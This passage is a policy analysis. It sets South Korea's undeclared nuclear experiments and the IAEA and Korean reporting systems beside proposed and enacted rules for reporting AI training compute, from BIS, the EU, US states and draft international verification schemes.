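A diplomatic source in Vienna told the Arms Control Association, for *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past*, that higher officials had probably known about the experiments, given the number of scientists, the expensive equipment and earlier efforts to deceive the IAEA. David Albright, an American analyst of nuclear programmes, inferred from the enrichment level that "someone wanted to develop a capability to make nuclear weapons", according to Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009).

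South Korea's past made such suspicions plausible. According to Kerr, the country began a nuclear weapons programme in 1974 and formally ended it in late 1976 under American pressure. In 1978 the CIA inferred from South Korea's purchases of lasers that the country might have a small isotope separation programme, but the agency had no evidence of experiments with uranium.

Kang and colleagues, though critical of KAERI, rejected the idea that the experiments were part of a state weapons project. They argued that the enrichment experiments had no specific plan or support from senior policymakers, and that making weapons material would have required much larger equipment. In *Toward Greater Transparency in Non-Nuclear Policy*, a study for a research institute in Seoul, Cheon also denied that the incident showed that the government wanted weapons, but accepted that the South Korean nuclear establishment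 was "poorly regulated". Another analyst, whom Cheon quotes, warned that once scientists have mastered the physics of laser enrichment, scaling it up is mainly a matter of engineering.

Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, thought the Board had been too lenient. Even so, in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* he saw no indication of military involvement and no grounds for inferring a policy of concealment, although some of South Korea's early actions could be read as attempts to hide past failures.

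The government's account of the laser experiments is believable but unproven. Its account of the 1982 plutonium experiment is weaker. Kang and colleagues say the ministry did not learn of that experiment until 2003, yet the IAEA had raised the matter with South Korea in 1999. Even if nobody in the ministry knew the answer then, the ministry had good reason to press KAERI for one.

If the ministry did not know about the experiments, that would also reveal a serious weakness in the reporting system. As late as March 2004, South Korea assured the IAEA that the laser programme involved no nuclear material. If officials believed this, they were passing on what KAERI's researchers had chosen to tell them, without being able to check it.

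### The Board's decision

The Board concluded its discussion on 26 November 2004. In a chair's statement, published by the IAEA (2004), it called South Korea's failures a matter "of serious concern". It also noted that the quantities were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued and that South Korea was cooperating. It added that the events showed "the utility of the Additional Protocol".

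The Board did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance, a finding that it would have had to report to the UN Security Council. Goldschmidt considered the non-compliance clear. He thought the decision was partly political, because the Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance for much worse violations and South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. Global Issues called the outcome a "free pass" and reported that South Korean officials had pressed the Director General to leave the enrichment out of his report.

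The Board could have recorded South Korea's violation without punishing it. One argument for leniency is that harsh treatment could discourage other governments from disclosing old work, but a referral to the Security Council need not be harsh. Earlier in 2004 the Board had reported Libya to the Council "for information purposes only", and Libya's relations with the United States continued to improve. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that a constructive referral of South Korea could have shown Iran and North Korea that honesty about violations leads to a peaceful settlement. Goldschmidt later proposed a similar referral, for information only, after the IAEA had concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material in 2007 was in peaceful use.

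South Korea's declaration brought it bad publicity. Cheon says that an American newsletter, the *Nelson Report*, obtained part of the confidential declaration, and that the ministry then published the main facts on 2 September to calm suspicions. Newspapers later quoted diplomats and IAEA sources on details such as the 77% figure. Cheon blamed the leaks on loose control of IAEA staff. This is hard to prove because the sources were anonymous, but the episode shows that the IAEA's confidentiality rules may not protect a declaration once it becomes news.

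### A control agency outside the institute

Before the disclosures, the Technology Center for Nuclear Control, which supported the ministry on safeguards and helped to check nuclear work, was affiliated with KAERI, the country's main nuclear laboratory. In October 2004 the government replaced the center with the National Nuclear Management and Control Agency, which it kept separate from KAERI. Cheon lists information under the Additional Protocol among the new agency's tasks, along with compulsory education in nuclear control for scientists and other nuclear workers.

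The Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC) has done this work since 2006. It had 113 employees in 2023, according to *Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC)* (2023), a profile by RCARO, the office of an Asian nuclear cooperation agreement. KINAC has fewer employees than Japan's data centre, and it also handles export controls, physical protection and cybersecurity.

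The law changed less than the institutions, because South Korea had already created a legal duty to report. Min and Kim (2003), in *Comparison of the Additional Protocol with the Atomic Energy Act*, explain that a January 2001 amendment let the science minister order researchers to report. It also let officials and IAEA inspectors enter research premises, question people and take samples. The detailed notices needed to implement this were still drafts in 2003. Min and Kim, who worked at KAERI, judged the legal preparations almost complete. They saw no need for a rule on private research, because they did not regard the protocol's weaker duty on such research as an obligation. Less than a year later, KAERI admitted to the experiments.

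Today the reporting duty is in Article 98 of the Nuclear Safety Act. *A Study on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Obligations of Nuclear Fuel Cycle Research* (Yang, Lee and Shin, 2018) describes it as covering government-funded fuel-cycle research. Research that uses special nuclear material is reported through the national accounting system instead of in a separate research report. Yang and colleagues, who work at KINAC, think researchers are quite likely to break the rule because there is no separate procedure for determining whether a government-funded project counts, so they have to decide for themselves.

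Other laws could catch some of these projects, but they also have gaps. Government projects that involve sensitive exportable technology are supposed to receive a security classification, but KINAC's review for this is optional, so a project can go ahead unclassified without KINAC having seen it. Yang and colleagues want to make the review compulsory. They also recommend briefings and brochures for researchers, which BIS tried with American universities in 2008.

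KINAC still holds such briefings. The programme for the Korean Nuclear Society's *KINAC-IAEA Joint Workshop on IAEA Safeguards Activities* (2026) devoted the afternoon of 6 May 2026 to what states and nuclear operators must tell the IAEA. IAEA staff were to explain how they check declarations against published information and satellite images, and a KINAC speaker was to discuss the challenges of applying the protocol in South Korea.

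KAERI now has a computer system for its reports. *The operational strategies of KAERI's IAEA Additional Protocol system* (Jung, Lee and Kim, 2024), by members of KAERI's safeguards team, describes how the system imports the institute's list of research projects and alerts every project manager to report relevant work. The system sorts more than 900 projects a year into reportable and exempt, and links each reportable project to the buildings where it takes place. KAERI reports by the end of March, which leaves KINAC about six weeks to compile the national declaration.

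This should stop a busy manager from forgetting to report, and Jung and colleagues say it has caught many human errors. They caution, however, that managers still decide whether their own projects count. KAERI responds with training and repeated alerts, and Jung and colleagues would like future software to make the check automatically. Such software could find a project whose description mentions reprocessing, but it would have had more trouble in 2000, when the scientists enriched uranium within a project on separating the isotopes of non-nuclear materials.

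## Reporting of AI computing power: rules tried and agreements proposed

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which collects the American nuclear reports, proposed collecting quarterly reports on artificial intelligence too, but it never put the proposal into force. Companies training the largest AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters would have reported their current and planned activities. The proposal is the closest parallel to nuclear reporting so far in the reporting of compute, the computing power that companies use to train or run AI models.

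### What BIS wanted to know

The proposal carried out part of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. According to the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have had to notify BIS if it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

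- train an AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations
- acquire, develop or come to possess a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second for AI training, with its machines connected at more than 300 gigabits a second

Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 of them. At its full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform the 10^26 operations that make a model reportable. At 40% of that speed, it would take about a month.

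However, the H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the draft did not specify a number format. An owner of 60,000 chips could therefore have been above or below the threshold, depending on the format used. The draft did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations.

The company would have sent its notice by email on the 15th of January, April, July or October. BIS would have replied with detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing to BIS.

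The questions had to cover four topics:

- training activities and plans, and how the company protected the training from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them
- other information on safety, reliability or risks to national security

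These topics mostly concern models, so a company that owned a cluster and rented it out would have had little to report. The executive order required owners to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. BIS would presumably have asked for those facts too, though the draft regulation does not list them.

The duty applied to universities and research centres as well as firms. It also applied to the foreign branches of American companies, whereas BIS's nuclear rules cover only activities in the United States.

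### What the companies objected to

BIS estimated that up to 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each. The average location outside a nuclear site spends less than a working day on its nuclear forms. Three business associations told BIS that the 333-hour estimate was far too low, though none offered its own figure.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said a company would spend the time consulting the people who run its computers, train its models, test them and forecast its customers' demand, and then its lawyers. The Chamber misread 333 hours as the most that BIS expected any company to spend, when it is the average if 15 companies share the 5,000 hours. BIS thought there might be fewer than 15 companies, and with only five, the average would be 1,000 hours.

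The associations had better evidence than the seven companies on whose guesses about draft forms BIS still bases its nuclear estimates. BIS had already sent AI developers a compulsory survey on the same subjects in January 2024, and some of the associations' members had presumably answered it.

Their requests would have made the system more like the nuclear one. The Chamber wanted yearly reports. In its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Computer & Communications Industry Association would have accepted half-yearly ones, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. It also wanted owners of an unchanged cluster to be able to confirm that the cluster was still running, much as a laboratory sends BIS a No Changes Report. BIS had promised something like this in its explanation of the draft, but the wording of the regulation was unclear.

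The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish such information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. The associations still asked for an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. They may not have needed one, because there is already a general exemption for information that another statute protects. That exemption covers the nuclear reports and would probably have applied here too.

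Their complaint about email was stronger. In its *Response to RIN 0694-AJ55* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association objected to encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate message, since an intruder in the mailbox would find both. It suggested a secure website like the one the federal cybersecurity agency runs for software makers. Officials had published the first nuclear declaration by mistake in 2009, so companies had good reason to ask how their information would be handled, as well as about the law.

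### How the proposal ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office (Wiley, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO*, 2025). BIS had not issued a final rule by then (Baker McKenzie, *AI tug-of-war*). A general freeze on new regulations also paused the proposal. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, some Republicans in Congress had already objected that the Defense Production Act was the wrong law for the purpose.

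The freeze also halted a separate proposal from January 2024, under which American cloud companies would have reported foreign customers who tried to train large models on their machines.

The nuclear reporting duty would have been harder to remove. An executive order also divides that work among the agencies, but if a president revoked the order, the treaty and the 2006 statute would remain in force.

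### The laws in December 2026

As of December 2026, the European Union is the only jurisdiction discussed below that makes developers disclose how much compute they used. The American states ask mainly for safety documents.

| Law | Status | Does it require a compute figure? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Yes, above 10^25 operations | Risk assessment, incident reports |
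| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Published safety frameworks, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | Published safety frameworks, incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | No | Similar duties, and independent audits from 2028 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the BIS draft. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The notice must show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means estimating its training compute. The developer must also keep technical documents that include the training compute and time, and give them to the Commission on request.

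Companies send these notices directly to the Commission, while nuclear research reports in the EU go to the member states. The AI Act places the duty to notify on whoever develops a model and puts it on the market. Article 52 does not require the owner of a large cluster to notify the Commission of it, and a company that trains a model only for its own use may fall outside the Act.

California's law covers developers above a compute threshold, again 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Neither duty requires them to state how much compute they used.

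New York's law requires large AI developers to report an incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the state has already opened registration for them. A register would at least give officials a list of whom to ask, and BIS has no such list for nuclear research. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers.

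### The chip rule of November 2026

BIS issued a rule on AI chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting round the limits on chip exports by renting chips in a third country. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) It is a licensing rule and adds only limited reporting.

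Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. They are exempt if the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States and certain reporting requirements are met. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the exporter, or whoever re-exports or transfers the chips, must meet those requirements.

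BIS will therefore learn more about chips that American companies install in those five countries. The exemption does not restore the quarterly reports on training runs or require the owner of a cluster in Texas to report anything.

The rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that supply computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. Exporters need a licence if they know such a customer will get access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H100 chips, less than a hundredth of the cluster in the 2024 draft. Data centres already serving these customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will learn from the applications about arrangements it previously had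 no right to see.

### Three proposals for declarations between states

Under all the rules so far, companies report information to their own government or to the Commission. Several proposals would add the second stage of the Additional Protocol, in which an international body receives and checks the information.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban large-scale AI training while letting existing services such as ChatGPT continue. AI chips would operate at declared clusters under continuous monitoring. A technical body, the CTB, would coordinate checks in which inspectors rerun declared work to see whether the results match. Limits on the connections between chips, or their speed, would make it harder to train new models on machines meant for running old ones. The draft cites the IAEA's monitoring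 as a precedent and argues that governments have often continuously monitored private commercial premises.

This goes far beyond the Additional Protocol, which forbids the IAEA from systematically verifying the declarations made under it. It is closer to the older safeguards on nuclear material, because a ban needs constant checking.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual plan. Countries would first share information, and an International AI Agency would later try out inspections of data centres. The agency would visit only the largest clusters and might check only a few randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. The plan is explicitly modelled on the IAEA, including its slow start. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its members agreed its standard inspection terms only in the early 1970s, and the Additional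 Protocol came in 1997.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes relying less on developers' own reports. Cloud companies would check who their customers are, officials would track critical components, and chips would send usage data through a tamper-resistant channel. Auditors would visit data centres, and satellites and electricity records might reveal undeclared clusters.

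The paper calls the IAEA's system "a vital role model" and gives it too much credit for uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, before inspectors had been there. The paper's other example, North Korea, is better because the IAEA's own analysis found discrepancies in the country's first declaration.

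Under each plan, a state would still have to get the facts from the companies that own or use the clusters.

### What triggers a report

Nuclear research is reportable because of its subject, so a publicly funded test of a reprocessing solvent is reportable even if one student does it on a laboratory bench. Reporting under the compute rules depends on size and mostly not on subject, apart from BIS's plan for a separate survey of biological models.

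For a company, a number is easier to apply than the line between basic science and process development. It can estimate training compute from the hardware (chips × speed × time in use) or from the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points to published methods of both kinds. A common rule of thumb for the second is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers a model learns and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold in the BIS draft.

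If the developer then improves the model with another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total rises above 10^26. California and the EU both include the later work in the total, though this model had already passed the EU's lower threshold. The BIS draft applied to "any AI model training run" above the limit, so a developer could have argued that it had carried out two smaller runs. CCIA complained that BIS's definition of a training run was unclear. Both CCIA and SIIA asked for a standard way of counting, based on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

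Others doubt that compute is the right thing to count. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, told BIS that a compute threshold is a poor indicator of risk and could miss highly capable models that use less compute. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a threshold that catches the most dangerous models one year may miss them two years later. Thresholds for nuclear material are more stable because the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes from year to year.

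Officials can raise or lower a threshold, and the executive order required the Commerce Department to keep its thresholds up to date. An AI law could refer to an outside list of thresholds, as Japan's nuclear law does with the protocol's list of manufacturing activities, so that legislators wouldn't have to vote on each change.

### How many would report, and how quickly

BIS expected up to 15 companies to report on AI in 2024, compared with about 100 organisations that report on nuclear work. All would have been large technology companies, and BIS had already written to the developers it knew of. For nuclear reporting, BIS has to find people who may never have heard of it, such as chemistry professors, but it would not have had this problem with AI.

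That advantage depends on a high threshold. If a treaty set its threshold at a few hundred chips, the cluster size in BIS's new export rule, it would cover many more companies and probably some universities. Collecting reports from open-source projects would be even harder. The Center for Data Innovation warned that these projects do not fit rules based on who owns and possesses a model. A group of volunteers may also have no obvious person to sign the report.

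Under the American schedule for nuclear declarations, more than sixteen months can pass before the IAEA learns of a project, which would be too slow for AI. A cluster at BIS's threshold could finish a reportable training run in about a month. If AI companies reported on the nuclear schedule, the government might learn of a model only after the company had released it and started on the next one.

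This is why BIS asked about plans for the coming six months. The yearly reports the Chamber wanted would save companies work, but they would serve BIS's purpose only if they covered a full year ahead, and few companies can predict their training that far ahead. A better compromise might be a yearly report on clusters, which take a long time to build and stay in one place, with a separate notice before a large training run. The EU's two-week deadline already works somewhat like such a notice, because developers know before they start roughly how much compute they have set aside.

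### Rented computing

A nuclear laboratory normally works in its own building, so the same organization knows about the work and controls the site. An AI developer may instead train a model on chips that belong to a cloud company, possibly in another country. The cloud company knows how many chips it has and who rents them, but the developer may be the only one that knows what the chips are computing.

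The BIS draft would have dealt with this by having the developer report the training run and the owner report the cluster, so that BIS could compare the two. But if a developer had used several clusters that were each below the limit, only the developer would have had to report. If it failed to do so, BIS would not have learned of the work from any owner's report.

Somebody would have to collect figures from owners below the limit and add them up, as with small sales of deuterium in the EU. BIS now does this in part for foreign data centres by counting "linked" ones together if they share work as a single system, even if they are at different sites.

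American law long treated renting computers differently from selling them. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, another Wiley alert, explains that the November 2026 rule narrows this position but does not abandon it. Governments that based their AI reports on export records would therefore have missed most rented computing before that rule.

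*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a different model, in which cloud companies would monitor their customers as banks do to prevent money laundering. Banks must know who their customers are and report suspicious ones, though the banks themselves aren't under suspicion. This model seems to fit rented chips better than the nuclear rules do, but it would put cloud companies in the uncomfortable position of reporting on customers that may be their competitors in AI.

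### Secrets and military use

The AI questions covered much more than the short nuclear forms do, including a company's future training plans, the known dangers of a model and how the company protected its weights. A rival would want the training plans, and a foreign intelligence service would want details of the security measures. All the leading companies' reports would have gone to the same government mailbox.

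A narrower report would avoid much of this. The three facts about a cluster covered by the executive order (its existence, location and computing power) reveal about as much as a nuclear manufacturing form. A large data centre is often visible from nearby or in satellite images anyway. Even so, a competitor could use the exact number of chips to estimate how large a model the cluster's owner might be able to train.

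In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons, because it feared losing trade secrets. The treaty still has no formal verification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* draws on this case when it recommends limiting AI inspections to a few racks in the largest data centres.

Military exclusions are another problem. The United States can leave nuclear activities out of its declaration for national security reasons without explaining why, and the EU AI Act does not apply to AI for purely military or defence purposes. An AI treaty with an exclusion that wide could lose much of its value, because the same chips can run a chatbot or a military system, and a government could move a training run into a defence data centre without declaring it.

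*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes attaching secure devices to the chips in selected data centres, including military ones cut off from outside networks. Only a minimal statement that the work had complied with the rules would leave the data centre, and other states could verify it. If the devices worked and other states trusted them, those states would learn more than the IAEA does under the American exclusion. But a defence ministry would also have to accept foreign-approved hardware in its most secret computers, which may be harder to achieve.

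The stated purpose of BIS's 2024 proposal was to make sure that the American defence industry could get safe and competitive AI models. Unlike the nuclear reports, the AI reports would have helped one government strengthen its own forces, and that government would have been very unlikely to share them with its rivals.

### Who would receive a declaration

When the Additional Protocol gave the IAEA new powers, the agency had already existed for forty years and had inspectors, secrecy rules and agreements with most states. No comparable body receives information on compute. The European Commission receives it from companies that sell models in the EU, and California's emergency office receives incident reports, but neither passes anything to other governments under a duty like the Additional Protocol's.

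States might begin without a new agency or a formal treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a suggestion by Heim and colleagues to follow the Financial Action Task Force, whose member countries adopt common rules against money laundering and review each other's compliance. Each state would keep the reports it collected, as it does with banks' reports, so other states would learn whether it had a working system but not how many chips it had.

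Membership would be awkward under either model because the United States and China matter most to any AI agreement. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states, which offered the IAEA only what they chose to. An agreement that copied the nuclear terms too closely would therefore require the least from these two countries.

### Noticing a missing report

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the IAEA as an example of a body that checks declarations for both correctness (the stated facts are true) and completeness (nothing is missing). Completeness has been the weak point of nuclear reporting on research.

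Missing reports may be easier to detect for large AI clusters than for laboratory research. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and the chips come from a handful of suppliers, while a laboratory testing solvents leaves few signs outside the building. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the BIS proposal, wanted a register of chips so that the bureau could compare companies' reports with the hardware they had bought. BIS has no similar record for checking reports of privately funded enrichment research.

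*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists further checks, including chip inventories, factory inspections and joint monitoring of the gates where chips enter and leave a data centre. It rates gate monitoring as feasible within two years, since data centres already have fences and cameras. Some of the other checks are less reliable. For instance, it is difficult to work out from outside what a data centre is doing if it mixes old chips with new ones or AI chips with other kinds.

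Finding an unreported training run inside a known data centre is much harder. In South Korea, inspectors found plutonium particles in a shielded room fifteen years after the experiment. But a training run leaves electronic records, which its owner can delete, and does not change how the chips look. The technical body in the draft treaty could repeat work that a company had declared, but this would reveal undeclared work only if the declared work did not account for all the chips' time.

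The paper on secure devices proposes a cross-check, which is to match every publicly available model to a verified training run. If they all match, a large secret run is less likely, because companies usually train models to sell them. The paper acknowledges that its devices cannot reveal anything about data centres that lack them. The cross-check would also miss a model that a government trained for secret use.

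In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked that the BIS draft include a way for individual employees and outsiders to report voluntarily. People may notice things that instruments miss, and a large training run involves many engineers who could report them. But KAERI's laser experiments involved about 14 scientists and stayed secret for four years, so voluntary reporting is useful alongside other checks but should not replace them.

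The European Commission can also add a model to its list if it learns that the model is above the threshold and nobody has reported it. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish the list while protecting trade secrets, so journalists and rival companies can look for omissions, which they cannot do with the American nuclear reports.

### The case for and against the nuclear model

Supporters of the nuclear model argue mainly from precedent. Rival states have accepted inspectors in sensitive places for decades, and private companies have sent in reports without much trouble. Like nuclear material, AI chips come from a few producers, and officials can count them. On this view, a treaty could begin with clusters, which are large and few, and add harder subjects later.

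*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more cautious, noting that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and can't enforce its findings alone, and that an AI agency would face the same limits. The paper also relays the view that the Chemical Weapons Convention's control of precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, is a strong analogy for controlling chips. The convention allows a state to demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that none has ever taken place.

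The secrecy objection is strong against reports on training methods and security, which are very valuable to competitors, and against inspectors who might see them. It is much weaker against a yearly statement of where a company's large clusters are and how powerful they are. In 2024 the American business associations asked BIS for fewer reports, clearer definitions and a safer way to send the reports, but did not ask it to abandon reporting. Companies could have made much the same requests about the nuclear forms.

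The objection to using compute as a measure is harder to answer. If developers need less and less compute to build a dangerous model, the reporting threshold must keep falling to cover it, and each cut brings in more companies with smaller and less visible clusters. The system would then lose the advantages of large data centres and start to resemble the search for unknown nuclear laboratories. Supporters can reply that the most capable models have so far needed very large clusters, so reports on those clusters would still cover the developers that governments most want to know about. This reply is persuasive for the next few years but weaker for a treaty meant to last as long as the nuclear one has.
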